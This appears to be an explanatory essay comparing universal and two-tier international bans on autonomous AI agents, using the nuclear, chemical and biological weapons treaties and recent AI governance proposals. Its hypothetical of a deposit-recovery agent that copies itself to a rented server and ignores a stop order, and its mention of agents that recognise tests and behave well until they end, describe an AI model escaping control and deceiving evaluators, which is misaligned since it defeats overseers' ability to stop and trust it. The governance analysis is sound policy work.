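# Universal bans on autonomous AI agents that bind the great powers too

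## One rule for everyone, or agents for a few

A universal ban on autonomous AI agents would be an international prohibition that applies equally to every party, including the great powers and the states or international bodies that detect and stop violations. The main alternative lets a few trusted states or bodies keep such agents and denies them to everyone else. Arms control offers a model for each design. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 leaves five states with nuclear weapons, while the Chemical Weapons Convention and the Biological Weapons Convention require even the great powers to give up chemical and biological weapons. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) treats the NPT and the Chemical Weapons Convention as the two strongest precedents for binding AI rules, since both combine legal duties with inspections. The two treaties differ, however, on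 whether the great powers must give up the weapons.

### Services, agents and rogue agents

Suppose a student has come home from a year abroad and her old landlord is keeping her deposit. She pastes his letter into an app, which translates it. The app is an AI service, an AI system that performs a bounded task on request and pursues no goal beyond it. She then tells a different system to get the deposit back. It reads the lease, writes to the landlord, looks up the local tenancy rules, drafts a complaint to the housing office, and decides what to do next after every reply. This second system is an AI agent, a system that pursues a goal over many steps, choosing and taking actions itself. If she approves each letter before it goes out, she is still directing it. If she leaves it alone for three weeks, it is an autonomous AI agent, one that acts for long stretches without a person approving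 its steps.

Now suppose the money arrives and she tells the agent to stop, but it has copied itself to a rented server that neither she nor the company behind the agent can reach. The copy keeps sending demands. It is a rogue agent, meaning an AI agent acting outside the control of anyone entitled to stop it. An agent that someone deliberately released with no way to recall it is also rogue.

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Drexler used machine translation as his example of a service that could become superhumanly good and stay safe. He treated agents as one class of product that provides services. But the line between services and agents is blurrier than the deposit story suggests. In Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* of Drexler's report, the reviewer wondered whether a system could plan for a situation with few past examples, such as defence against a nuclear attack, without being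 an agent, and whether developers who train for general competence might create agents unintentionally.

Many capable rogue agents are a greater worry than one that pesters a landlord. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, head of the AI developer Anthropic, warned that swarms of agents could take over the internet in as little as six months (Berkowitz, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*).

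### The two-tier design and its nuclear model

A two-tier regime is a set of rules that let some parties hold what they deny to the rest. (In the talks on autonomous weapons, "two-tiered" has another meaning, which SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, describes: rules that prohibit some of these weapons and regulate the others.)

The NPT separates its two tiers of states by date. Article IX of the *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, published by the UN disarmament office (UNODA), defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had made and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. The treaty recognises five, which InDepthNews lists as China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. Article I forbids them to pass weapons on or help others make them, but does not stop them from keeping their own or building more. Article II forbids every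 other party to make or acquire nuclear weapons. In exchange, Article IV gives those parties a right to peaceful nuclear technology, and Article VI commits all parties "to pursue negotiations in good faith" on ending the arms race and on nuclear disarmament, but sets no deadline for disarmament and no ceiling on warheads.

Fifty-eight years later the five still have their arsenals. Ballawar (2026), in *Slow Drift Towards Catastrophe*, points out that the New START treaty expired in February 2026 with no successor, which left American and Russian strategic forces without binding limits for the first time since the early 1970s. In May 2026 the NPT's review conference ended without an agreed document, as the previous two had. BASIC's *A Broken Bargain?* takes this as a sign of deeper strain, in which states increasingly interpret the treaty's obligations as separate even though they were meant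 to support one another.

It is hard to say how much of this comes from the inequality itself. According to the Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026), much of the trouble in May came from one sentence saying that Iran could never seek, develop or acquire nuclear weapons. The American delegation insisted on the sentence and Iran rejected it. The 2022 conference failed over a Ukrainian nuclear plant under Russian occupation, and the 2015 one over a proposed conference on a Middle Eastern zone free of weapons of mass destruction. So a dispute over disarmament by the five was not the immediate cause of failure in any of the three years, although Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) puts part of the blame in 2026 on their resistance to discussing it seriously. Still, the quarrel with Iran was partly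 about the tiers. Iran objected that the draft no longer condemned the attacks on its inspected nuclear sites by the United States and Israel, two states that have the bomb.

Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, applies the nuclear model to AI in some detail. Under his Secure Chips Agreement, a state could import advanced AI chips only if an international agency had certified its regulation of frontier AI, the most capable systems. A joint project of the United States and its allies could then carry out the largest training runs. The chip rule is only mildly two-tier, because any state can earn certification, whereas the NPT reserves nuclear-weapon status for states that exploded a bomb before 1967. The allied project is more exclusive. Belfield writes about training large models, but a two-tier regime for agents would look much the same. Only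 the enforcers could run agents, and they would do so partly to catch agents run by others.

A government can also create tiers without a treaty. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign access to its Mythos and Fable models, less than two weeks after the company announced it was extending Mythos to governments and institutions in fifteen partner countries. Washington later lifted the restriction. In *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race*, Winter-Levy (2026) sees the episode as the beginning of a world of AI haves and have-nots, which he expects if progress is fast and others cannot copy the leading systems.

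### Abolition and freeze

A "universal ban" can mean abolition, under which nobody may run autonomous AI agents, or a freeze, which bans building more capable systems but leaves existing ones in use. The student would keep her deposit agent under a freeze but lose it under abolition, which would still allow her the translation app and perhaps an agent whose every letter she approves.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, have drafted a freeze article by article. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and their aim is to stop anyone from building AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. The draft sets its limits in training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that go into training a model:

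- Above 10^24 FLOP, training is forbidden. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model of 2025, took about four times that much.
- Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, developers need approval and must accept monitoring.
- Below 10^22 FLOP, they need neither.

People may keep using existing models. Any cluster of chips with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, must be kept in a monitored facility.

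A cap on compute does not by itself stop AI from improving. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given level of ability to a third each year. At that rate, a developer who stays under a fixed cap could, after three years, train a model that would have taken 27 times as much compute at the start. Their draft therefore also restricts research into algorithms. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, assumes a compute cap without such restrictions and concedes that AI development would continue under it.

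Abolition has a different difficulty, because it governs what people do with a model once they have it, whereas a freeze mostly governs training, which for the largest models takes thousands of specialised chips. Scher and colleagues, writing in November 2025, wanted to act early because once a system exists that could cause a catastrophe simply by running, the rules must also cover running it, and they expected such controls to be more invasive. If Amodei's warning ten months later is even roughly right, the dangerous systems may already exist, or will before any treaty could enter into force, and a freeze would leave them running. A treaty could contain both prohibitions, since abolition alone would let developers keep building more capable models as long as nobody ran them as autonomous agents.

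People inside the AI companies have asked for a slowdown, which is milder than either banning agents for everyone or allowing them only to a few, because it would leave today's agents in use. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 employees of these companies asked the US to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) reports that Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk all said in September that development needs to slow down.

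The terms "abolition" and "freeze" don't specify how long the ban lasts. The MIRI draft is meant to stay in force, potentially for decades, until researchers can show that they know how to make such systems safe. Finke finds that most proposals to limit AI expect the limits to end eventually, but that some authors want certain capabilities never to be built.

### Three kinds of equality

"The same rules for everyone" can mean that all parties face the same prohibition, that all accept the same inspections, or that all have the same say in decisions. People who argue about fairness in AI governance often switch between these meanings. A treaty can impose the same prohibition on all parties without giving them the same say in decisions.

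The NPT is unequal in all three respects. Its prohibition on having the bomb applies only to the states that lacked one in 1967. Article III requires only those states to accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency. And under Article VIII no amendment can pass without the votes of all the nuclear-weapon states, so any one of the five can veto a change to its own privileges. (States on the Agency's board at the time have the same veto.)

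MIRI's draft agreement would bind every party to the same ban without giving them all an equal say in decisions. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) says that the first article follows the wording of the NPT's, but the draft drops the NPT's tiers. No signatory may develop or deploy superintelligence, and the United States, as Scher and colleagues acknowledge, would give up its lead. Every party is also subject to inspections, though the draft makes special provision for the United States and China to check compliance by their own means. The agreement is governed by an Executive Council whose initial members are the United States and China, though others may join later. The stated reason is that an agreement can adapt faster when fewer parties have to approve a change. The NPT's review conferences lend that argument some support. They work by consensus, which gives Iran the same power to withhold agreement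 as the United States, and the last three have ended without agreement.

A universal ban may not satisfy people who object to the United States and China running the world. Vashistha (2026), in *America, China, and the Costs of the Bipolar AI Race*, complains that the rest of the world has little say in how AI is built, tested and governed. Under MIRI's draft, Kenya or Brazil would face the same prohibition as the United States but have no vote on when to lift it.

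### What speaks for each design

Fairness is the most familiar argument for binding everyone. ICT4Peace's *Sovereignty, Access, and Extreme Risks* (2026) quotes the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, who told the Security Council in December 2024 that AI haves and have-nots would mean "perpetual instability". Safety is another argument, because every holder of powerful agents is one more place from which an agent can escape or a thief can copy it, and even trusted holders have accidents. A holder can also abuse its position. An enforcer that runs the only capable agents has an advantage over every other state, and over its own citizens, that no inspector can match. Scher and colleagues make a similar point about superintelligence, which they think one to ten people might end up controlling.

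The case for two tiers is mostly about defence. If a rogue agent gets loose, a world without agents has to fight it with people and AI services, and the agent may be faster than the people and more flexible than the services. Drexler hoped that good enough services could do the job. If he was wrong, a universal ban would leave the defenders without the agents they need. A two-tier regime is also easier for powerful states to join, because they give up so little. The NPT has 191 parties, and NTI, a nuclear-security organisation, credits it and the institutions around it with preventing a world of 30 or 40 nuclear-armed states. India, Pakistan and Israel got the bomb without signing the treaty, and North Korea got it after leaving, so nuclear weapons still spread, but slowly. Keeping the spread slow may not be good enough for software that copies itself.

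The argument from defence also has a weak point. Scher and colleagues expect some AI-enabled attacks, possibly including biological weapons, to be cheap to mount and infeasibly hard to stop. Even where defence can eventually win, as in securing critical computer systems, they expect attackers to be ahead for a time. If so, the enforcers' agents might fail when they are needed. That is a reason to value those agents less as a defence, but it doesn't show that the world would be safer without them.

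A ban that binds everyone must first define what it forbids. For the student's AI, the line between a permitted tool and a prohibited agent lies somewhere between approving every letter and checking in after three weeks. States also need a way to verify that others comply, which is difficult because an agent can run on the same chips as a translation service. Unless the treaty lets a few laboratories keep agents for defensive research, enforcers would have to stop violators and deal with any agent already loose without using the banned systems. The United States and China would also have to consent, each knowing that the other could keep a hidden copy.

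## How the chemical and biological weapons treaties bind every party

The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), in force since 1997, and the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), in force since 1975, impose the same prohibition on the United States as on Malta. Before them, states had only the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which banned using these weapons in war but not making or storing them. Some governments weakened it further when they joined by reserving the right to use the weapons against states outside the Protocol, or against an enemy who used them first, as *Chemical and Biological Weapons' Disarmament* (Poli, 2022) explains. A state that obeyed the Protocol therefore still had a reason to keep a stockpile.

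### What the chemical weapons treaty requires

Article I of the CWC removes that reason. In the treaty text reproduced in the Alva Myrdal Centre's *CWC*, each party undertakes "never under any circumstances" to develop, produce, acquire, stockpile, retain or transfer chemical weapons. The article also bans using them, preparing to use them, and helping anyone else do what the treaty forbids. A party that has just suffered a gas attack may answer with bombs or tanks but not with gas, so it has no lawful use for a reserve. The treaty defines chemical weapons by their purpose, so the ban also covers newly invented poisons. Police may use tear gas on a crowd, but soldiers may not use it as a method of warfare, partly because a state might otherwise hide a chemical arsenal among its riot-control supplies.

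A new party to the chemical weapons treaty has 30 days to declare what it holds, according to a guide to the treaty's articles from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which runs the inspections. It must then destroy its weapons and destroy or convert the factories that made them, while inspectors watch. The U.S. *Senate Executive Report 104-33* gives the deadline as ten years after the treaty took effect, so it fell in April 2007.

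Industry is harder to monitor than stockpiles. The Los Angeles Times' *Accord Reducing Chemical Arms to Be Signed Today* (1990) pointed out that virtually any insecticide plant can make nerve agents. The CWC sorts the chemicals of most concern into three schedules. Schedule 1 covers those with almost no use except as weapons, such as sarin. Schedule 2 covers chemicals with some civilian uses. Schedule 3 covers those that industry makes in bulk, such as phosgene, which killed soldiers in the First World War and is now used to make plastics. Companies report production above set amounts, and inspectors visit some of them to check.

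The negotiators had trouble deciding how much of the chemical industry to monitor. An early draft concentrated on plants that handled Schedule 2 chemicals. In *The Chemical Weapons Negotiations at a Critical Juncture* (1990), Johan Molander, a Swedish negotiator giving his own views, estimated that about 1,000 plants would each need a first inspection and a written agreement within six months. At 50 to 100 working days per agreement, this would take 50,000 to 100,000 working days and still leave large parts of the industry unmonitored. He suggested that many more plants file declarations and that inspectors visit a selection at short notice. The finished treaty extends beyond the three schedules to plants that make large amounts of other organic chemicals. Any party can also demand a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a site it suspects.

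### The plan to keep 2%

The CWC nearly had two tiers. In September 1989 President George H. W. Bush told the UN General Assembly that the United States would destroy 98% of its chemical weapons in the treaty's first eight years if the Soviet Union joined. It would destroy the last 2% within ten years, but only "once all nations capable of building chemical weapons sign" (Bush (1989), in *Address to the 44th Session of the United Nations General Assembly*). By his count more than 20 nations had the weapons or could make them, and if any one of them refused to sign, the United States could keep its last 2%.

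The reserve was for deterrence. The Christian Science Monitor's *International Chemical-Arms Ban Draws Closer* describes the theory that the United States should be able to retaliate in kind if a rogue state outside the treaty attacked with chemical weapons. The case for letting enforcers keep AI agents is similar.

According to Molander, the United States at first also wanted to keep producing binary weapons after the treaty took effect. These weapons hold two less toxic chemicals that combine into a nerve agent. The United States gave up production under pressure from Congress, industry and Mikhail Gorbachev, but kept the reserve.

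The Soviet Union was less attached to the 2%. Its chief arms negotiator, Viktor Karpov, said in 1989 that Moscow would eliminate any agreed amount, "even 100%" (Los Angeles Times' *Soviets OK Chemical Arms Cuts*). But in June 1990 Moscow agreed to accept the reserve in return for an end to American production. Each side would cut its stockpile to 5,000 tons and then, once a global treaty existed, to 500. In the treaty's eighth year, a conference of all the parties would decide what to do about the rest. Any state that had declared its chemical weapons before the end of 1991 could veto that decision, and at the time only the United States and the Soviet Union had declared theirs. The veto would therefore have let the two largest possessors keep their last weapons for as long as either wanted.

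Molander reports that the plan met an "indignant outcry" from the non-aligned states at the Geneva talks and "sullen, silent despair among most allies". The draft treaty already required every party to destroy all its chemical weapons within ten years. Molander thought the plan would defeat its own purpose, because states would be reluctant to join a treaty that might never fully apply to its two most powerful members. He also thought it exaggerated the value of chemical weapons, which might encourage other states to acquire them. A French study that the Los Angeles Times cited in 1990 gives some support to his view of their value. It held that a stockpile needed at least 1,000 tons to matter militarily, twice what each superpower proposed to keep.

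The quarrel also spread to inspections. Western and East European states wanted extra visits to chemical plants outside the routine system, but a number of non-aligned countries, backed by China, refused even to discuss the details. Molander could not tell how much they were retaliating for the way the West had treated their concerns and how much they disliked more inspections and the cost. If retaliation played a part, the superpowers' claim to a privilege was making the treaty harder to verify.

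His own solution was a review from the sixth year on, in which no one would have a veto. Parties would never use chemical weapons against each other, but until the final date for destroying the weapons, they could still use them to retaliate against states outside the treaty.

### What changed in 1991

Bush went further on 13 May 1991, when he announced that the United States would forswear chemical weapons "for any reason, including retaliation, against any state" once the treaty was in force, and would destroy all its stocks within ten years without conditions (Bush (1991), in *Statement on Chemical Weapons*). He also proposed dealing differently with states that stayed out, by having parties refuse to sell them materials related to chemical weapons. The holdouts would lose trade, and no party would need to keep a stockpile because of them.

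The Gulf War had a lot to do with the reversal. Iraq had chemical weapons but did not use them against the American-led coalition. The Los Angeles Times editorial *Wiping the Slate Clean* (May 1991) argued that this made it hard to insist on a capacity for chemical retaliation. At a meeting earlier that month, the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson said that Washington had decided at a high level not to reaffirm retaliation in kind, probably because it had decided not to answer an Iraqi gas attack with gas. *Confidential Conference Notes* (1991) records that one participant said the Americans had threatened to use nuclear weapons instead, while Meselson had heard that they had threatened to occupy Baghdad. On either account, the United States had means of deterrence besides chemical weapons. Not everyone at the meeting accepted that chemical weapons were of so little use, and an Israeli participant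 confirmed that Israelis feared Syrian chemical weapons could slow their army's mobilisation.

The sacrifice was also smaller than it looks. Tucker's *The Chemical Weapons Convention* recounts that Congress had already ordered the destruction of the older, ready-filled weapons in 1985, so most of the stockpile would have been destroyed anyway. The end of the Cold War made deals between Washington and Moscow easier but also took some of the urgency out of the global talks, according to conference proceedings on the website The Trench (2018), which credit the Gulf War with pushing the negotiations to a conclusion.

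The 2% demand was probably not the only cause of the delay of about 20 months that the Los Angeles Times editorial blamed on it, since the negotiators were also stuck on inspections and retaliation. But states were signing the finished treaty in January 1993, 20 months after Bush's reversal. His administration called it "truly stabilizing and nondiscriminatory" (Bush, in *Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States*).

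Some Americans objected to holding every country to the same rules. In August 1991 the Heritage Foundation's *Four Principles for Curtailing The Proliferation of Biological and Chemical Arms* urged Bush to withdraw his offer and keep a small arsenal for retaliation. The Heritage Foundation's *The Chemical Weapons Convention* later argued that a treaty treating all nations alike ignored America's special role in global security. The think tank wanted an exception for the United States like the one in the NPT. The Senate approved the treaty anyway in April 1997, accepting the same prohibition as every other party, but Congress made exceptions to the inspection rules. American law allows a president to block a challenge inspection and requires inspectors to have their samples analysed inside the country. The Congressional Research Service's *Chemical Weapons Convention* warned that other states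 might use these exceptions as an excuse for their own.

### Seventy-two thousand tonnes

Destruction took much longer than ten years. According to UN Geneva (2007), by August 2007 inspectors had certified the destruction of nearly 24,000 tonnes of chemical agents, a third of the declared total. Five of the six states with declared stockpiles had obtained extensions. The United States had destroyed 46% of its stockpile and Russia 22%, and both had until April 2012, the latest date the treaty allows.

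Russia and the United States both missed the 2012 deadline for destroying their chemical weapons. Russia finished in September 2017. The United States finished in July 2023, eleven years late, when workers at an army depot in Kentucky destroyed a rocket filled with sarin, the last weapon in any party's declared stockpile. In *Preventing spread of chemical weapons in an era of rapid technological change*, Clapham and Hotchkiss (2025), who both work for the OPCW, put the total declared at over 72,000 tonnes. The 2007 figures imply an American share of about 28,000 tonnes, and the Soviet Union had put its stockpile at 40,000, so the two great powers had to destroy more than nine tenths of the total.

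Local protest and engineering problems seem to have caused the delays more than any wish to keep the weapons. In 1990 Molander had already predicted problems with the environment, the technology and public opinion. By then, the Soviet Union's only destruction plant had closed after protests from nearby residents. Still, both states openly broke a treaty deadline, and the other parties had little choice but to accept this. In 2011 they voted 101 to 1, with Iran against, to let the work continue under closer reporting. They might have been less patient with a small country that was eleven years behind schedule.

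India's record is good evidence that a treaty with equal terms can attract states that won't join a two-tier one. It stayed out of the NPT, which it considers discriminatory, but it joined the CWC at the start, declared a chemical stockpile, and had destroyed all of it by 2009.

In October 2025 Clapham and Hotchkiss counted 193 parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention, home to 98% of the world's population, and four states outside it. Israel has signed but not ratified, while Egypt, North Korea and South Sudan have done neither. South Korea believes that the North has thousands of tonnes of chemical weapons. So if the United States had kept to its 1989 condition, it would still have 2% of its stockpile today, and Russia would have had good reason to keep as much.

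### A ban without inspectors

The BWC takes up fewer than four pages, against 167 for the CWC. Poli goes through it by article:

- Article I bans developing, producing, stockpiling, acquiring or retaining germs and toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for peaceful purposes, and also the weapons to deliver them. Protective work, such as making vaccines, remains legal.
- Article II gives parties nine months to destroy what they have or turn it to peaceful use.
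- Article III forbids them to pass any of it on or to help others make it.
- Article IV requires each party to prevent the same activities by anyone on its territory.

The Biological Weapons Convention bans use only implicitly. It reaffirms the Geneva Protocol, and a state that may not possess a weapon can hardly use it lawfully.

These duties are as equal as those in the CWC, but nobody checks whether parties meet them. The BWC created no organisation, and it doesn't require parties to declare their stocks or admit inspectors. A party that suspects another can ask for consultations under Article V or complain to the UN Security Council under Article VI. The Council's five permanent members, which are also the five nuclear-weapon states of the NPT, can veto any action against themselves. For decades no party complained to the Council, until Russia in 2022 accused the United States and Ukraine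 of breaching the treaty at laboratories in Ukraine. The Council rejected Russia's call for an investigation.

Since the 1980s the parties to the Biological Weapons Convention have promised to send each other information about their laboratories, defence programmes and unusual outbreaks of disease, though the promise is political and not legally binding. In 2006 they set up a small support unit in Geneva to collect and circulate the reports.

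### The Soviet programme

The Soviet Union signed the BWC in 1972 and was one of the three governments that kept its official text. Within about two years it set up Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation that became a large part of the biggest biological weapons programme in history. Tens of thousands of people worked in the programme, on diseases including anthrax, plague and smallpox.

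In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected a weapons programme but had no right to inspect the site. The BWC has no provisions for verifying compliance, as a chronology by the Federation of American Scientists notes. Meselson and his colleagues could not show until the 1990s that most of the victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory.

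Outsiders learned how large the Soviet programme was mainly from people who had worked in it. Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of its institutes, defected to Britain in 1989, and in 1992 Boris Yeltsin admitted the programme had existed. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, later wrote that he and his colleagues had believed the Americans were cheating too. The United States had in fact ended its offensive programme before the treaty, but without inspections it had no good way to prove this.

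### The failed protocol

From 1995, a group of BWC parties negotiated a protocol that would have added most of what the treaty lacked. Poli describes an international body that would have received declarations, made routine visits to declared sites, carried out challenge inspections, and investigated suspicious outbreaks. In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft, arguing that it would expose defence and commercial secrets without making cheating much easier to detect. The talks had stopped by August. *Efforts to Strengthen the BTWC with a Legally Binding Protocol* (Mathews, 2022) reports that later attempts to restart them, including one in 2011, failed.

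The American complaint about detection had some merit. An army needs chemical agents in bulk (about a ton per mile of front, according to the Los Angeles Times), and making and storing that much is hard to hide. But germs multiply, so even a small illegal stock can matter militarily, and an inspector who finds nothing learns little about what a site will hold a few months later. The negotiators came to doubt that "verification" was the right word, and they used "transparency" in the final draft. These difficulties were a reason to expect less of inspections, but it's less clear that they were a reason to have none.

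An AI agent resembles a germ more than a nerve gas in that a copy is small, easy to hide and able to multiply. However, running many copies takes a lot of chips, which inspectors may be able to find.

### Violations under inspection

Parties have also broken the CWC, even though it has inspectors. Syria kept using chemical weapons after it joined in 2013. In March 2018 Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer, and his daughter fell ill in the English city of Salisbury after contact with Novichok, a nerve agent of Soviet design. Both survived, but the poison killed a woman that summer after her partner found the discarded container. The OPCW's laboratories confirmed the poison's identity. Britain blamed Russia, which denies responsibility. Less than six months before the attack, the OPCW had certified that Russia had destroyed all of its declared stockpile. Inspectors can certify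 the destruction only of what a state has declared, and Russia had never declared Novichok. In 2020 OPCW tests found a poison of the same family in the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny.

In 2024 and 2025 the OPCW confirmed that samples from the front in Ukraine contained CS, a tear gas that soldiers may not use as a weapon, but it did not say who had used the gas. Ukraine blames Russia, and the United States has also accused Russian forces of using chloropicrin, a choking agent used in the First World War. Russia denies both accusations.

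If the accusations are right, a great power has broken each treaty, but the known violations differ considerably in scale. The Soviet Union ran a secret weapons industry for most of two decades under the BWC. Russia is accused of violating the CWC by poisoning individuals and using irritants on the battlefield, after destroying some 40,000 tonnes of chemical agents in front of inspectors. The inspections probably explain some of the difference, but the Soviet programme was also a Cold War programme, and by the 1990s both great powers saw much of their chemical stockpiles as an expensive nuisance.

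The chemical and biological weapons treaties show that great powers can accept the same prohibition as everyone else, as a universal ban on AI agents would require. In 1991 the United States gave up a privilege it had wanted to secure an equal ban on chemical weapons. The Soviet Union accepted an equal ban on biological weapons in 1972, but equal terms alone did not make it comply.

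## What a ban on agents would prohibit

A programmer at a hospital can use the same AI model in three ways. If she asks it why the appointment system is slow and it answers, she is using an AI service. If it rewrites the slow parts while she reads each change and approves or rejects it, she is using a supervised AI agent. If she gives it the passwords, tells it to move the whole system to a new database and leaves it to work alone for a day, she is using an autonomous AI agent.

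The model is the same file of numbers all day, probably running on the same chips. The only changes at six o'clock are that people stop watching and a small, ordinary program starts to feed the model the result of its last action and prompt it for the next one. An inspector who examined the file could not tell which of the three uses the hospital makes of it. The drafters of a ban therefore have to decide whether to prohibit a kind of model, a way of running it, a purpose, or certain actions by agents.

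### Banning by purpose

The negotiators of the CWC faced a similar problem, because the chlorine that disinfects a city's water can also kill soldiers. They solved it with a general-purpose criterion, a rule that bans a thing for every purpose except listed permitted ones. Under Article II of the treaty, any toxic chemical is a chemical weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose and "the types and quantities are consistent with such purposes". A waterworks may therefore keep tonnes of chlorine, but a soldier who packs it into a barrel to drop on a town has made a chemical weapon. The permitted purposes are peaceful ones such as industry, farming and medicine; protection against chemical weapons; military uses that don't depend on poisoning anyone; and law enforcement.

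The Chemical Weapons Convention bans the use of any toxic chemical as a weapon, whether or not it is on the treaty's three schedules. The ban covers chlorine, which is on none of them. It also covered the Novichok used in Salisbury in 2018, although the parties didn't add Novichok agents to Schedule 1 until 2020. A ban that doesn't depend on a list is attractive for AI because a list of banned designs would be out of date within months.

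However, the criterion would ban very little if it were applied to agents unchanged. Suppose a treaty forbade anyone to run an AI agent except for medicine, research, commerce and other peaceful purposes. It would allow the overnight run at the hospital and almost everything else people do with agents. It would prohibit agents that armies or criminals run to attack someone, but an agent can go rogue without a malicious owner. The student who wanted her deposit back had a lawful purpose when she started the agent that later escaped. The owner's intention is a much poorer guide to the danger of an AI agent that may get out of control than to the danger of a nerve agent, which mostly harms people when somebody decides to use it.

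The words about types and quantities apply better to agents. Moving a database takes one agent, access to two servers and perhaps a day. If an inspector at the hospital found a thousand copies of the agent, a credit card and permission to rent computers abroad, the inspector could object that the job doesn't require them, without having to prove what anyone there intended.

Drafters could also keep the criterion's structure, in which everything is banned except what is listed, but list permitted ways of running AI instead of permitted purposes. The list might include answering questions, taking actions that a person approves one at a time, and narrow jobs such as driving a car. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) use this structure for the related problem of limiting the computing power that AI companies use to make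 AI more capable. They start from the position that all of a company's work could count, then exclude some kinds, such as narrow safety research. They would rather count some harmless work by mistake than miss work that speeds up AI, and they want a definition that holds even when companies rename their activities to escape it.

An exception for approved actions would probably fail that last test. If the programmer gets 400 approval requests in an afternoon, she will soon stop reading them, and the hospital could hire somebody just to click "approve". The treaty would then have to specify how much attention counts as approval. That standard would be hard to define, and compliance with it would be even harder to inspect.

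### Planning, autonomy and intelligence

In *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (*Science*, 2024), Cohen, Kolt and colleagues tried to define the dangerous kind of agent directly. Their concern is "long-term planning agents", which are algorithms designed to produce plans and to prefer one plan over another because it is expected to serve a goal better over a long time. They want governments to control the resources needed to build such agents and to prohibit developers from building sufficiently capable ones. They would ban building these agents, not just using them, because tests can't establish that they are safe. Testing a capable agent is dangerous if it has a real chance to escape. Without that chance, the agent might recognise the test and behave well until it is over, so the results may reveal little.

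Under this definition, a ban would cover either all three of the hospital's uses or none of them. If the developer trained the model to finish long programming jobs, the model is arguably a long-term planner. If it is also capable enough, the ban would have prohibited building it, even to answer questions about slow software. But the developer could reply that no training task lasted more than an hour. Someone would have to decide how long a task must be to count as long-term, and whether a model that trained on one-hour tasks but then works for a day is a long-term planner.

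In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025), Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for download, rank systems by how much control people give them. The ranking depends on how people run a model, not on how developers trained it. At the lowest level, the model's output has no effect on what the surrounding program does next. At higher levels, the model chooses which tools to use and whether to continue. At the highest level, it writes and runs new code. They argue that the risks to people grow with each level, and they oppose building systems at the highest level.

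This scale makes the distinction that a ban needs. The question ranks lowest and the overnight run highest. The edits fall in between, because the model writes the code but the programmer decides whether to run it. However, a programmer who has a model and permission to use it under supervision can add this kind of autonomy in an afternoon, by writing a program that removes the supervision. The scale also doesn't measure ability, so an agent that writes and runs bad code ranks as high as one that writes and runs good code.

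In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), the physicist Anthony Aguirre also considers ability, locating the danger in systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence. A self-driving car is autonomous and good at driving, but it isn't general. In the morning, the hospital's model is general and intelligent but not autonomous, while overnight it may be all three. This definition is attractive because people could keep very powerful tools as long as each one lacked at least one of the three properties.

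But all three come in degrees, so two governments could disagree for years about whether a given system was "highly" general. Aguirre therefore adds caps of 10^27 FLOP for training a model and 10^20 FLOP per second for running it. The second cap is roughly the combined speed of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, far more than the hospital needs for a night's work. Even a very capable agent could stay well under both caps.

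### Banning what agents do

Governments could also keep agents legal but prohibit them from certain conduct, such as copying themselves to other computers, buying computing power without permission or resisting shutdown. The hospital could still use the model in all three ways, as long as the model stayed inside the hospital's systems overnight. In the first stage of MIRI's suggested path to its agreement, the United States and China would adopt a modest rule of this kind by jointly promising not to use AI for purposes such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure.

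A rule of conduct can bind the people who run an agent, but some lawyers also want to build it into the agent. In *Law-Following AI* (2025), O'Keefe and colleagues propose designing agents to refuse illegal actions, even when ordered to take them. The Institute for Law & AI has explored the same idea for treaties. A treaty-following agent at the hospital would refuse to copy itself to an outside server if a treaty forbade it, even if the programmer told it to.

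This might help enforce a treaty that allows agents. It can't do much to enforce a ban, since an agent that obeyed one would have to refuse to run at all. It also assumes that developers can make an agent reliably obedient, which Scher and colleagues argue they can't yet do. A model's behaviour comes from hundreds of billions of numbers, called weights, that an automated process sets during training, and nobody can adjust them by hand to give the model a particular goal. If developers could make agents that reliably obeyed a treaty, there would be much less reason to ban them.

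### What the MIRI draft limits

The November 2025 draft agreement by Scher and colleagues avoids most of these judgements by counting the arithmetic operations used in training. It aims to prevent superintelligence, which it defines as AI so far beyond human thinking that it could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody can safely test a system against that definition, so the draft presumes that anyone who trains AI beyond the treaty's limits without authorisation is trying to build superintelligence. A company that trained a model with 10^25 FLOP would break the treaty even if it only wanted the model to schedule hospital appointments. The presumption removes the need to prove intention, which is part of the offence under the general-purpose criterion.

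Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what models can do, but nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it, so they limit training compute instead. Besides the ban above 10^24 FLOP and the monitoring from 10^22, the draft sets a separate limit of 10^23 FLOP for post-training, which is further training after a model's first long run. Any training of a model that existed before the treaty counts as post-training. By the middle of 2025 there were between 50 and 100 models above 10^24 FLOP, and many developers had published the weights for anyone to download. Governments can't get those copies back, but they may be able to stop people from making large changes to them, because large changes take many chips.

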